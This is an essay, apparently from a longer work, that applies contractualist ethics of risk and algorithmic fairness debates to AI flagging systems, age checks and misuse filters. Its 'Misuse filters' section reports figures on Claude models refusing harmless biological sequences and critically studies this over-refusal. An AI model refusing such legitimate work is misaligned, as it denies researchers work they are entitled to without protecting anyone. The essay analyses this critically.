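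A chatbot's flagging system can resemble air travel, since it reads its users' messages but may protect people who have never used the chatbot. Suppose the planners threaten only the 750,000 people who don't share the wrong flags. Those people now gain 5.33 points each, but the other 250,000 each lose the full 5.96, with no protection to offset it. The system is therefore no longer permissible, as it was when the 250,000 shared in the protection.

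On Waymo's figures, self-driving cars hit far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, so they don't benefit riders at the expense of pedestrians as a whole, even though they may appear to. A pedestrian who never hails a robotaxi still benefits when one replaces a human driver. In breast screening, the only question is whether the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms for the woman who takes the test. They may do so for a woman of 60 but not for a woman of 30, whose risk of cancer is much lower.

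### When a flag singles someone out

Judging rules by each person's prospects can make terrible rules look acceptable. Scanlon originally rejected this ex ante view because it could justify forcing a few randomly chosen people to undergo painful, dangerous medical experiments. Everyone might expect to gain from the rule, since the research would help millions and each person's chance of being chosen would be tiny.

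Frick answers with what he calls the decomposition test. When a policy involves a series of voluntary actions, each action must be justifiable to each person at the time it is taken. The forced experiments fail because, once the doctors begin to operate on an unwilling subject, that person no longer has good prospects. The risky vaccine passes because the injection is still the best option for each child when the nurse gives it.

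James thinks the issue with forced experiments is how heavily a person's interest in controlling their own body weighs against saving lives, rather than the probability of harm. He also imagines an execution lottery in which a first draw decides whether anyone will die and a second decides who. The odds of an execution are so low that the second draw has never taken place. People living under the lottery would surely have grounds to object, although it has not harmed any of them.

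Breast screening does well on the decomposition test because a biopsy is usually in a woman's own interest once the software has marked a suspicious area. Reports to the police are harder to justify by this test. Before launch, each innocent person has a 1-in-100,000 chance of a wrongful report. Once the reviewers have settled on 18 names, each report burdens a known person for somebody else's benefit, and that person is still more likely innocent than not.

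The report may still be justifiable. Suppose the flagged man has threatened one particular woman, as the Florida man threatened his former girlfriend. On the figures above, there is a 44% chance that the flag is right and a 50% chance that a correct report leads to effective help. Reporting him therefore gives her a 22% chance of being saved, worth about 222,000 points. The man's complaint is 50,000 points even if we assume that he is innocent, and about 28,000 if we discount it for the chance that he is not. Her complaint is much stronger, so the operator should report him.

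Suppose instead that he has threatened to kill an unspecified pupil at a school of 500. Spread over the pupils, the same 22% chance is worth about 444 points to each, so his complaint is far stronger than any one pupil's. Even if he planned to kill ten of them, each pupil's complaint would come to only about 4,400 points. If the operator compares complaints one at a time, as the test appears to require, it is allowed to report a threat against one woman but not a threat against a whole school, which hardly anyone would accept. The test keeps ex ante contractualism from permitting forced experiments, but applied strictly, it would also rule out one of the most clearly justified uses of a protective system.

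A contractualist can reply that the flagged man's complaint is weaker than it looks from these numbers. Scanlon assessed complaints from standpoints described in general terms, and someone who has written detailed threats is in a different position from a stranger chosen by lot. The police want to stop him from doing something, whereas the doctors want to use their subject's body. This reply works reasonably well for people who wrote alarming things, even as a joke, but is much weaker for someone whom a surveillance system flags because 15 innocent facts about him happened to match a list.

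### Lost records and glass boxes

Rüger mainly objects that ex ante contractualism gives ignorance a moral importance it does not have. In his variant of the selective vaccine case, tests have shown that the vaccine will fail exactly 1,000 of the million children, but a computer failure has destroyed the link between results and names. Each child now has, as far as anyone knows, a 1-in-1,000 chance of being one of them. An ex ante contractualist must therefore treat the vaccine as permissible, like the risky one, but reject it if a technician restores the database. Rüger sees no relevant difference between the two situations, since the vaccine would fail the same 1,000 children in both.

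He also imagines two such vaccines, each failing a different group of 1,000 children. We pick one at random and then discover the names of the children it will fail. If we then switched to the other vaccine, we would just be holding a second lottery in favour of the children whose names we happened to learn.

Many real detectors resemble the lost-records case more than the risky vaccine. A person's writing habits or the density of her breast tissue may largely determine in advance whether the software will make a mistake about her. An operator who has never checked which users bear the errors can tell a million users that they all face the same small risk. If an audit then shows that most of the wrong reports fall on 5,000 writers of horror fiction, the operator can no longer justify the system to them in that way, so it seems to have had a reason not to do the audit.

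Frick has a partial answer. He considers a vaccine for which an expensive test could identify the children who would die. He permits vaccinating without the test only because there are justifiable limits on what we must spend to identify them. Checking which users a detector wrongly flags usually costs little compared with running it, so an operator who skipped the check could not plead ignorance, though one who checked carefully and found nothing could.

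Rüger uses a second case to argue that the view adds up small harms after all. A villain holds 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, and you can see that Zeta is in the only one made of thin glass. You must choose whether he fires at Zeta's box, which will kill her, or at the 25 thick boxes, whose splinters will permanently disfigure the people inside and reduce their lives from 10 points to 9.5. If you refuse to choose, he will kill everyone. Any contractualist will save Zeta, because she would lose 10 points and each of the others only 0.5.

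Then the villain makes the boxes opaque, so nobody knows who is behind the thin glass. Each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being that person. Each expects a score of 9.62 if the villain fires at the thin box and 9.52 if he fires at the thick ones. An ex ante contractualist who would have saved Zeta must now let the person in the thin box die.

Some algebra shows why the charge of hidden aggregation is serious. With *n* people behind thick glass, killing the person in the thin box improves everyone's prospects when

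0.5 × *n* / (*n* + 1) > 10 × 1 / (*n* + 1), which simplifies to 0.5*n* > 10.

The simplified inequality is the one a utilitarian would use. With 19 thick boxes the person in the thin box lives, and with 21 that person dies, though none of the disfigured hostages would be worse off than with 19. Rüger quotes C. S. Lewis's observation that if two people each have a toothache, nobody feels the combined pain.

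Frick calls his method "counting the numbers without aggregating". On his account, the extra hostages matter because they change each hostage's odds. A guardian who cared about only one hostage and knew no more than you do would also ask the villain to fire at the thin box. This is a good answer if the aim is to serve each hostage's interests on the available evidence. Rüger points out that one hostage is already standing behind the thin glass, and the guardian's advice is no use to that person.

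In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer offers ex ante contractualists a way to agree with Rüger about such cases. Steuwer would discount complaints by objective risk rather than by our ignorance of who will be harmed. The person in the thin box and the children in the lost records would then have complaints at full strength, because nothing about their position is still left to chance. Rüger doubts that physical chances of this kind exist and thinks a moral theory should not depend on them. The change would also weaken the case for protective systems, since the gain of 2.51 points for everyone depended on not knowing whom the detector would misread. If the horror writers' habits already determine that, their complaints are far stronger than the average suggests, even if the operator could not have found out who they were.

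### One known person against many unknown ones

Frick also uses complaints based on prospects to defend giving priority to identified people. A trapped miner named Jones will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could make the mine safer for 100 other miners, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. Frick would rescue Jones, even though the safety work would save two lives on average, because Jones faces certain death while each of the 100 can complain only about a difference of two percentage points.

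Rüger replies that the argument favours Jones because his complaint is the largest, not because we know his name. The argument therefore cannot explain why Zeta's life should matter more when the glass is clear, since all the hostages have equal prospects when it is opaque. He also thinks combining the miners' risks is less objectionable than adding up headaches. A headache is no worse when many other people have one too, but if enough miners run a small risk of death, one of them will probably die.

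If 1,000 other miners work in the mine, rescuing Jones leads to 20 deaths on average, and Frick admits that his theory "goes too far" when it still favours the rescue. He proposes supplementing it with other principles, such as a concern for the overall loss of life. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, reached a similar conclusion about public health, where saving the people most at risk can conflict with saving the greatest number. John argued that ex ante contractualism fits our intuitions in many of these cases and identifies considerations that any ethics of risk needs, but that it may not fit them all.

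Rüger thinks the supplement is ad hoc. Ex post contractualists could add the same principle to their own theory, and the more often either side relies on it, the less that side's conclusions depend on contractualism itself. The supplement wouldn't help with the glass boxes either, where concern for total welfare also favours killing one hostage to spare 25 from disfigurement.

For operators, though, the supplement fixes the worst result of the decomposition test. An operator who gives weight to the overall loss of life can report the threat against the school, even though no single pupil has a complaint as strong as the flagged man's. That operator must still decide whether to assign scarce investigators to one woman with a known stalker or to a better detector that would save several strangers. Frick favours the woman up to some number of strangers, which he does not specify.

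## Third view: count the harm a person actually suffers

Ex post contractualists measure each person's complaint by the harm that person ends up suffering, and they don't discount it because nobody could name the person in advance. In the worked example, reviewers report ten innocent people to the police, and each of them suffers the whole harm rather than a hundred-thousandth of it. Ex post contractualists think the operator must be able to justify the flagging system to those ten people, whereas under the second view the operator can defend it by pointing out that it improves everyone's prospects.

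Sophia Reibetanz argued for this view in her 1998 article "Contractualism and Aggregation", with an example that Suikkanen retells. One hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains an unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to hit it. Only you can work the mine detector, but you are weak and the weather is bad, so clearing the field will give you pneumonia. The mine will do its victim ten times as much harm. For an ex ante contractualist, each labourer's 1% risk gives a complaint only a tenth as strong as yours, so you don't have to clear the field. Reibetanz thinks you do, because we know that one labourer will be badly hurt, and learning who it is would not make the injury any worse.

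### Choices we know we will regret

Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, adds an argument from consistency, using a case by the philosopher Joe Horton. A villain will either cut off one captive's hand or kill ten people picked at random from ten billion others. Each of the ten billion faces a one-in-a-billion risk, so a strict ex ante contractualist saves the hand. But once the villain has drawn the ten names, each of those lives outweighs the hand under the same theory, whichever names come up. An ex ante contractualist can foresee this, and Rüger thinks no rational person should make a choice they know will later be wrong by their own theory.

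According to Rüger, Frick responds that a choice that was right on the evidence stays right after we learn the names of the people affected, so there is nothing to regret. Rüger answers that Frick does not apply this reasoning to forced medical experiments, which he rejects even though everyone stood to gain at the start. The comparison is fair but not decisive, because the doctors must act again after the lottery, while nobody has to choose again after the villain's draw.

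Everyone would want Frick's risky vaccine, but an ex post contractualist has to choose the partial one, because otherwise some child will die. Rüger accepts that contractualism of this kind sometimes overrides what everybody wants, arguing that unanimity is a less secure principle than consistency.

### What the view asks of a flagging system

Ex post contractualism often favours protective systems, even though they make mistakes, because the dangers they guard against also have victims. In the earlier example, a person loses 50,000 points through a wrongful report and gains 1,000,000 by being saved. With eight correct reports, each with an even chance of leading to effective help, there is a 99.6% chance that the system saves somebody. That person's complaint against switching the system off is about 20 times as strong as the complaint of anyone it wrongly reports.

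This view also gives a better answer in the case of the man who threatens an unspecified pupil. Under Frick's test, the man's complaint outweighed any one pupil's because nobody knew which pupil was in danger. An ex post contractualist can count the endangered pupil's complaint without knowing who the pupil is. That complaint is worth about 222,000 points and the man's is worth 50,000, so the operator should report him.

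This view gives less protection to people who bear more than their share of the errors. When all the wrong flags fell on 100,000 people, the ex ante contractualist told the operator to repair the system or switch it off. An ex post contractualist has no such objection, because concentrating the errors on one group does not make any single wrongful report worse unless the operator reports the same people repeatedly.

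### One field, four kinds of danger

Reibetanz applied her rule only where it is certain that somebody will be harmed. Otsuka (2015), in *Risking life and limb*, tested that limit with a sequence of cases in which the certainty disappears, and Steuwer later extended it. The same changes can be made to the minefield:

- **Fixed strip.** One mine lies in a strip that already belongs to one labourer, but nobody knows whose it is.
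- **Drawn lots.** One mine lies in the field, and the labourers will draw lots for their strips tomorrow, when it will be too late to clear it.
- **Old shells.** Each of the 100 strips holds a shell with its own 1% chance of exploding.
- **Arms dump.** A buried arms dump has a 1% chance of exploding and injuring all 100 labourers.

In all four cases, each labourer has a 1% chance of injury as far as anyone knows, and the average number of injuries is one. The table shows the strongest complaint against your staying in bed, on a scale where your complaint against catching pneumonia is 1. You must clear the field when the figure is above 1.

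| Whose rule, and what it counts | Fixed strip | Drawn lots | Old shells | Arms dump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick: each labourer's own chance on the evidence | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reibetanz: the full harm, if somebody is certain to suffer it | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Otsuka: the average number of victims | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rüger: the chance that there is any victim | 10 | 10 | 6.3 | 0.1 |
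| Steuwer: each labourer's chance, given facts already settled | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Under Reibetanz's rule, the slightest chance that the single mine was a dud would reduce the complaint from 10 to 0.1. Otsuka avoids this sudden drop by discounting the complaint in line with the probability that someone will suffer the harm. The shells have a 37% chance of hurting nobody, but Otsuka balances that against the chance that they hurt several people, so only the average number of victims matters.

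Rüger objects that this brings aggregation back. No labourer has more than a 1% chance of being injured by the arms dump, and Otsuka reaches 10 only by adding up 100 small complaints. Rüger instead takes the strongest complaint anyone would have in each possible outcome and averages these, weighted by probability. This avoids adding up different people's complaints, but it takes no account of how many people are hurt. The figure for the arms dump would still be 0.1 if the explosion injured ten million people.

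The number of people harmed makes no difference under Rüger's rule in more ordinary cases either. If driverless cars would kill 10 people a year in a city and human drivers 100, somebody is almost certain to die either way, so the strongest complaints are equal. Suikkanen describes Scanlon's tie-breaker for such cases, which is to choose the option that gives the fewest people that strongest complaint. This correctly favors the driverless cars.

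Steuwer's row differs from the others because it separates "doomed" victims from "luckless" ones. The owner of the mined strip is doomed, while the labourer who draws it tomorrow is luckless, because there is a real chance of drawing another. Steuwer illustrates why this matters with a wartime story that its original teller could not vouch for. Pilots at an Allied base in the Pacific had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. Half of them could have stayed safe if the other half had flown with more bombs and too little fuel to return. The base rejected this plan, although it would have doubled the number of survivors. Steuwer thinks we object more to sending particular people to certain death than to giving everyone bad odds. Steuwer also answers the worry that physics may leave nothing to chance, replying that people can choose to toss a coin but not the exact force of the toss,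 so the result is still open for moral purposes.

Reibetanz, Rüger and Steuwer all treat some of the fields differently, although the average number of injuries is the same. Steuwer argues that ex post contractualists ought to want equal treatment for equal statistical losses, but cannot have it without adding up small complaints. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, argues that they should not want it. Suppose you must either fire a revolver with one loaded chamber in six at a person, or destroy a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing someone. The average number of deaths is the same, but Zameska says you should destroy the box, because contractualists owe a justification to actual people and the box may hold nobody. If someone is in the box, the two people have equal complaints and you could justify either choice, but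 you could never justify firing at a real person to protect an empty box.

The argument works for boxes, but it is weaker when Zameska uses it to favour identified people over statistical ones. Suppose that clearing the old shells would injure you as badly as a shell would injure a labourer. Zameska's reasoning seems to imply that you may leave them where they are, because you certainly exist and there may be no injured labourer. But all 100 labourers exist too, and it is only uncertain whether any of them will be hurt. It is also uncertain whether the revolver will fire, yet Zameska counts the person facing it as certain to exist. Zameska also admits that the argument implies you should destroy a box with a one-in-six chance of holding a hundred people, and blames this on contractualists' general refusal to add up complaints.

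### Aeroplanes, vaccines and other useful risks

Critics say that ex post contractualism forbids far too much. Falling aircraft parts will injure somebody under the flight paths, and losing an arm is worse than anything a flying ban would do to any one traveller. The view therefore seems to forbid all flying, and to forbid driving, construction and mass vaccination for the same reason.

Suikkanen mentions the reply that activities such as flying also save lives, so a ban would have victims with equally strong complaints. This is convincing for ambulances, vaccines against deadly diseases and most protective systems, but not for holiday flights. Another reply is that small conveniences add up over one person's life, and contractualists do allow adding up benefits within a single life. But Rüger seems right to doubt that even a lifetime of convenient driving outweighs somebody else's death.

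Under a third defence, which Rüger takes from the philosopher Alec Walen, people count as having waived their complaints if a gamble was in their own interest. That would permit the risky vaccine, but it does not apply to the Amish farmer who never flies, or to a man wrongly reported by a chatbot company whose system was never likely to protect him.

Endörfer thinks the critics exaggerate. On this account, a harm counts in full only if it is foreseeable, meaning roughly that each of *n* people has at least a 1-in-*n* chance of suffering it. Compensation can also reduce the complaints that remain. But under the foreseeability rule, whether an action is allowed depends on how many people a single decision covers. Steuwer imagines a pollutant that will make every Californian lose a little finger, and a chemical that neutralises it but gives each person a 1-in-40-million risk of death. If the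 state decides for all 40 million residents, there is a 63% chance that somebody dies, so the chemical may be forbidden. In a county of 450,000 people, the chance is only about 1%, so the county may use it. If every county does so, each Californian faces the same risk as if the state had used the chemical.

By the same logic, one company with a billion users might have to switch off a system that a thousand small companies could each run for a million users. Rüger answers a similar objection from Horton by saying that someone who makes a series of decisions should consider them together. That would stop a single company from evading the rule by launching in one country at a time, but it doesn't solve the problem of a thousand separate companies.

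Suikkanen's own solution is to let people complain about risks as well as harms. If someone plays Russian roulette on you and the gun doesn't fire, you still have a complaint. A person who is both harmed and put at risk can add the two complaints together, because both are theirs. In the vaccine case, a child who gets the partial vaccine suffers a paralysed leg and was certain to suffer it. A child who dies after the risky vaccine suffers far more but faced only a 1-in-1,000 risk. If complaints about risk are strong enough, the paralysed child has the stronger complaint overall, and we may produce the risky vaccine.

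Complaints about risk would have to be very strong for the paralysed child's total complaint to outweigh the dead child's. On Rüger's scores, paralysis counts as a loss of 2 points and death as a loss of 10. Suppose a complaint about risk equals the expected loss multiplied by some weight *w*. Adding this to the actual loss gives the paralysed child a complaint of 2 + 2*w* and the dead child a complaint of 10 + 0.01*w*, so the paralysed child's is stronger only if *w* is more than about 4. Having been certain to lose the use of a leg would then have to be more than about four times as bad as losing it. Suikkanen does not commit to this formula, and points out that some weighting will match whatever verdicts we find plausible. That protects the theory from counterexamples, but it also means an operator must already know the right answer to choose the weight.

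Rüger finally suggests giving up the ban on adding up harms across people. He concludes that both kinds of contractualism go wrong for the same reason, and that each needs at least some aggregation. Fried, who suspected that contractualists were already aggregating without calling it that, could reasonably take this as a concession.

### Which burdens may we add up?

Scanlon imagined a man called Jones, trapped in a television transmitter room and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Most people would rescue him however many millions are watching, but few think numbers never matter. According to *A new puzzle for limited aggregation* (Kowalczyk, 2024), many ethicists would save one life rather than any number of fingers, but would let one person die to save enough people from losing an arm. Limited aggregation is the view that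 we may add up harms only when they are close enough in seriousness.

Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, describes the most popular version, by the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. Claims compete if we cannot satisfy them all. We discard any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim competing against it, then add up the rest and satisfy the claims with the larger total. If death counts as 10, a lost arm as 3 and an interrupted match as 0.001, we might discard anything below a tenth of the strongest competing claim. Four lost arms then outweigh a death, but a billion interrupted matches do not, because we discard each of them before adding. Van Gils, in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism*, argues that Scanlon's followers can adopt a rule like this.

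The rule can make our preferences circular. Enough sprained ankles might outweigh a broken leg, and enough broken legs might outweigh a death, but no number of sprained ankles could outweigh a death. Given all three options, we would have no best choice, because we would prefer another option to each one. Francis acknowledges such cycles but still finds the view's conclusions more plausible than those of its rivals.

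A small risk of a grave harm is harder to classify. Francis imagines a 1-in-10,000 chance that all eight million New Yorkers will be killed, while 100 Texans face certain death, and we can help only one group. If a 1-in-10,000 risk of death is as trivial as an interrupted match, we should save the Texans. Francis would protect the New Yorkers, which saves 800 people on average, because they could lose their lives. Steuwer argues against treating such tiny risks as serious. When we can rescue only one of two dying people, and one needs an ambulance that has a tiny chance of killing a passer-by, treating that chance as serious would mean we always had to rescue the other.

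### Misuse filters

AI companies use misuse filters to stop their models from helping people do grave harm, such as making biological weapons. The filters also refuse some legitimate requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) measures how often Anthropic's two-stage filter refused real users' requests in its first week of use, and describes the rate as "acceptable". Whether that rate is acceptable depends partly on how we count small burdens.

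Suppose a filter handles 100 million requests a day and wrongly refuses 1 in 2,000, and each wrong refusal takes five minutes of the user's time. Over a year, users lose about 174 years in total. If a typical death takes away 40 years of life, someone minimising total harm would want the filter to prevent more than four deaths a year. Under limited aggregation, five lost minutes never count against a death, however many users lose them.

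But a misuse filter resembles the arms dump more than the single mine, because it mostly guards against a small chance of very many deaths. Suppose it lowers the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people by 1 in 100,000, which saves ten lives on average. Under Rüger's rule, only one death counts, discounted to a hundred-thousandth. That is equivalent to losing about three and a half hours of a 40-year life, so a single biologist who lost a day's work would have a stronger complaint, and the filter would have to be removed. This is a serious defect in the strict ex post view. Francis's treatment of the New Yorkers gives a much better answer, but without some minimum probability it could also justify refusing every question about biology to lower the risk by one in a trillion.

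Wrong refusals differ in how much time they waste, and some users get far more of them than others. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often three Claude models refused to screen biological sequences, some toxins and some harmless.

| Model | Toxins refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |

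These figures come from one specialised task, so they are weak evidence about everyday requests. But a biologist with 100 harmless sequences could expect Sonnet 5 to refuse about 38 of them. If those refusals delayed work on a vaccine, the loss could be serious enough to matter even when weighed against a risk of death. An operator should therefore look for the users its filter burdens most rather than rely on a low average, and perhaps give vetted researchers separate access.

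The comparison between models also suggests that many wrong refusals protect nobody. Sonnet 5 refused nearly six times as large a share of the harmless sequences as Opus 4.8, but the difference in their refusal rates for toxins could be due to chance. If a filter could refuse fewer legitimate requests and still stop as many dangerous ones, the claims of refused users and potential victims do not conflict, and the operator has no excuse for the extra refusals. Refusing almost nothing is not a solution either, since Haiku 4.5 let every toxin through and rejected only one sequence, which was harmless.

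### Age checks

Age checks also impose small burdens on very many people. A service estimates a user's age, for instance from a photograph or account activity, and treats anyone who seems too young as a child until they prove otherwise. A false positive is an adult mistaken for a child, and a false negative is a child mistaken for an adult.

Suppose a service with ten million adult users misjudges 5% of them as minors, and each of those 500,000 people spends five minutes proving their age. Together they lose nearly five years. Suppose also that the age check prevents an average of three suicides among children each year. Under limited aggregation, the check is justified, and it would still be justified if it misjudged ten times as many adults. The ex post contractualists also disagree less here than they do about misuse filters, because these deaths happen one at a time and there is a 95%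 chance of at least one in any year. Both Otsuka and Rüger give the child who would die a complaint close to full strength, though nobody can identify that child.

These figures are invented, and they leave out the adults who lose more than five minutes. Someone without identity documents may lose access altogether, and someone hiding from a violent partner may be afraid to send a photograph. Many age checks also keep children away from material that is unsuitable but not deadly. When the harm prevented is smaller, an adult's loss of access to advice about abuse is serious enough to count, and the number of adults who lose it also matters. A service that justifies its age check by pointing to suicides should apply the check only to the features that carry that risk and offer adults more than one way to prove their age.

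## Fourth view: spread errors evenly between groups

A wrongly flagged woman can complain that the operator harmed her, regardless of what happened to anyone else. She can also make what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* calls a comparative complaint. For example, she can object that an equally harmless woman from another group was less likely to suffer the same harm. The other three views leave little room for such comparisons.

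On the fourth view, a protective system is unfair if one group bears more of its false alarms or gets less of its protection. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari defend a principle that supports this view. Under this principle, people who are equal in the features that justify treating anyone differently should have equal prospects of benefit or harm, regardless of race, sex and other morally arbitrary traits. If only being dangerous justifies a flag, two harmless people should run the same risk of being flagged. Likewise, two people in equal danger should have the same chance of rescue.

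Comparing groups also reveals faults that don't show up in an average. A system can catch 90% of all dangers and still miss every danger to a group that faces 5% of them.

### Three measures that conflict

The false positive rate is the share of harmless people the system flags, and the false negative rate is the share of dangerous people it misses. If a detector's scores are calibrated, about 30% of the people in every group who score 30% turn out to be dangerous. If the same score meant a 50% chance of being dangerous for men and a 10% chance for women, a reviewer who treated equal scores equally would be far too hard on the women.

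Once an operator turns scores into flags, the closest equivalent of calibration is equal positive predictive value (PPV), which means that a flag is as likely to be right in one group as in another. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) reviews eleven measures of fairness and several proofs that they conflict. One of the proofs, by Alexandra Chouldechova, follows from the PPV formula in the worked example about planned violence.

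As before, *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of real dangers that the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless people it wrongly flags. Correct flags then make up *sb* of the population and wrong flags *f*(1 − *b*). The ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is also (1 − PPV) / PPV, so

*f*(1 − *b*) / *sb* = (1 − PPV) / PPV.

Here *f* is the false positive rate and *s* is 1 minus the false negative rate. Rearranging gives

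false positive rate = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − false negative rate).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, only the first factor can differ between them. Their false positive rates must then differ whenever their base rates do, unless every flag is correct.

Suppose a detector assesses 1,000 people from Eastside and 1,000 from Westside who were reported to the police for making threats. Of these people, 10% of those from Eastside and 20% of those from Westside are dangerous.

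| | Eastside | Westside |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous people | 100 | 200 |
| Dangerous people flagged | 70 | 140 |
| Dangerous people missed | 30 | 60 |
| Harmless people flagged | 105 | 210 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 11.7% | 26.3% |

A flag is equally reliable in both districts, and the detector misses the same share of dangerous people in each. But a harmless person from Westside is more than twice as likely as a harmless person from Eastside to be flagged.

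The operator could equalise the false positive rates by discarding five in every nine Westside flags at random. The remaining flags would still be right 40% of the time, but the detector would miss 138 dangerous people in Westside instead of 60. Discarding the weakest flags instead would miss fewer, but a Westside flag would then be right more often than an Eastside one. A more accurate detector for Westside could lower its false positive rate to 11.7% without missing any more dangerous people. Its flags would then be right 60% of the time, against 40% in Eastside, and the flagged people of Eastside could complain that a larger share of them were innocent.

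Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. If scores are calibrated, the average score for harmless people and the average score for dangerous people cannot both be equal across groups unless the groups have the same base rate or prediction is perfect.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Most of the philosophical debate grew out of COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica called it biased against black people, using figures from Broward County, Florida. Long (2020) sets out those figures in *Fairness in machine learning*. The last row of the table follows from the other three rows.

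| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of rearrest | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | about 63% | about 59% |

The critics' figures were right, and so were those of the company behind COMPAS, which replied that its scores were calibrated, since black and white defendants with the same score had about the same chance of rearrest.

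Long thinks the company's measure of fairness was better. On Long's account, a fair procedure sets its threshold by how bad each error is for the people concerned, and calibrated scores let judges apply that threshold to everyone alike. To equalise the false positive rates, judges would have to detain some white defendants while releasing black defendants with the same chance of rearrest.

Long's main argument uses the example of a fallible teacher who marks two classes. The stronger class has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and the weaker class has the reverse. In both, a fifth of the Bs go to papers that deserved an A. That makes 2 wrong Bs in the stronger class, or 10% of the students who deserved an A, and 4 in the weaker class, or 40%. Filbert, one of those four, complains that being in the weaker class made him four times as likely to get a wrong B. Long answers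 that the same teacher would have given the same paper a B in either class, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in the other class and no grounds to complain that the marking was unfair to his own.

Filbert might even be better off staying in the weaker class. Suppose the teacher marks the stronger class a little more harshly and gives it 12 Bs, 3 of them wrong. Its false positive rate is still only 15%, but now Filbert should prefer the weaker class.

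The argument shows that moving Filbert would not help him, but it doesn't explain why deserving papers in his class look so much like Bs. If the weaker class writes in a dialect that the teacher undervalues, its members have a good complaint, even though the teacher applies one standard to everybody. Similarly, the detector flags more harmless people in Westside because more of them resemble dangerous people on the features it measures, and whether that is fair depends on what those features are.

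Calibration also depends on what the scores predict. Long points out that COMPAS was calibrated for rearrest, but the courts want to know about crime. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the scores exaggerate how dangerous black defendants are.

### Coins and job applicants

Hedden agrees with Long about error rates and gives an example in which the predictions are about coins rather than people. Everyone in two rooms holds a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75% chance and 8 have coins with a 12.5% chance. In room B, 10 people have 60% coins and 10 have 40% coins. We predict heads for every coin above 50%.

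Half the people in each room will get heads on average, so the base rates are equal. But the false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, and the false negative rates are 10% and 40%, because room B has more coins that are close to fair. The predictions use only the labels, and nobody could make more accurate ones, so Hedden concludes that unequal error rates cannot be unfair in themselves. Calibration is the only one of the eleven measures that the example does not rule out as a requirement of fairness.

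The rooms also provide a counterexample to Long's claim that a calibrated score with a single threshold always gives the group with the higher base rate the higher false positive rate. If four more people with 75% coins join room A, its base rate rises to 54%, but its false positive rate is still only about 36%.

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, turns Long's argument against calibration itself. In the paper's example, past sexism has left only 20 of 500 female applicants qualified for a job, compared with 180 of 500 men. A hiring committee correctly judges 90% of qualified and 90% of unqualified applicants of each sex. Researchers who sent the committee identical CVs under male and female names would find no bias. But 84% of the men it approves are qualified, compared with 27% of the women, so its approval is stronger evidence that a man is qualified than that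 a woman is. An unqualified man cannot complain, because he would have had the same 10% chance of approval if he were a woman. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that neither equal error rates nor calibration is necessary for fairness.

This is a good reply to anyone who insists that flags must be equally reliable in every group. It is weaker against Hedden, who also rejects that requirement. Hedden requires calibration only for scores, and the committee gives only a yes or a no.

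Other critics doubt that we can learn much about people from coins. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply to Hedden, that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints. A coin's label describes that coin, whereas a risk score shows how often other people with similar records did something. Hedden admits that the rooms are unrealistic, because nobody has oppressed the people in room B and being in that room didn't affect their coins. The example shows only that unequal error rates are not always unfair, and such rates may still be evidence that something has gone wrong.

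### Groups that are already worse off

Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, start from the background injustice that Hedden leaves out. They argue that much of our knowledge, from medical research to computer vision, treats well-off groups as normal and works worse for everyone else. They consider a predictive model unjust if its makers could improve it for a systematically disadvantaged group without a disproportionate loss of performance for advantaged groups. They think the prediction itself can be unjust, apart from any harm caused by acting on it.

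On this view, it matters why a system performs poorly. Lazar and Stone accept that Hedden's coin example involves no injustice, since the gap is an innocent statistical effect and nothing is at stake. They judge exam-monitoring software more severely. It works worse on darker skin, partly because lighter skin is the default for cameras. They also hold powerful organisations to a higher standard than small ones.

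A bad prediction that nobody acts on doesn't seem to wrong anyone, but this hardly matters for protective systems, because somebody nearly always acts on their flags. Hedden also accepts that we sometimes have good reason to modify or abandon a fair algorithm because of how it affects a disadvantaged group, though he would rather correct the injustice elsewhere when possible. For example, a city worried about how a congestion charge affects poor drivers can keep the charge and cut their taxes. A company that runs a threat detector doesn't have that option, so it may have to change the detector.

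In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, Jorgensen is less concerned with accuracy than with who bears the burdens of law enforcement. Jorgensen argues that everyone is entitled to a fair share of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law, and that the state may not use some people's crimes to justify placing extra burdens on others. Jorgensen would therefore allow predictive tools only if people can know which features count against them and can deliberately avoid having them. Any burdens people cannot avoid must be shared fairly or bring larger benefits to the people who bear them.

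This gives the harmless people of Westside a clearer complaint than the error rates do. They could have avoided being flagged for writing detailed threats, but a flag based on their address or their relatives' arrests penalises them for other people's crimes. The higher rate might still be fair if dangerous people in Westside mostly threaten others there, because its harmless residents would then gain most from the correct flags. *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing* similarly argues that the focus on racial bias has distracted people from how the benefits and burdens of policing are shared.

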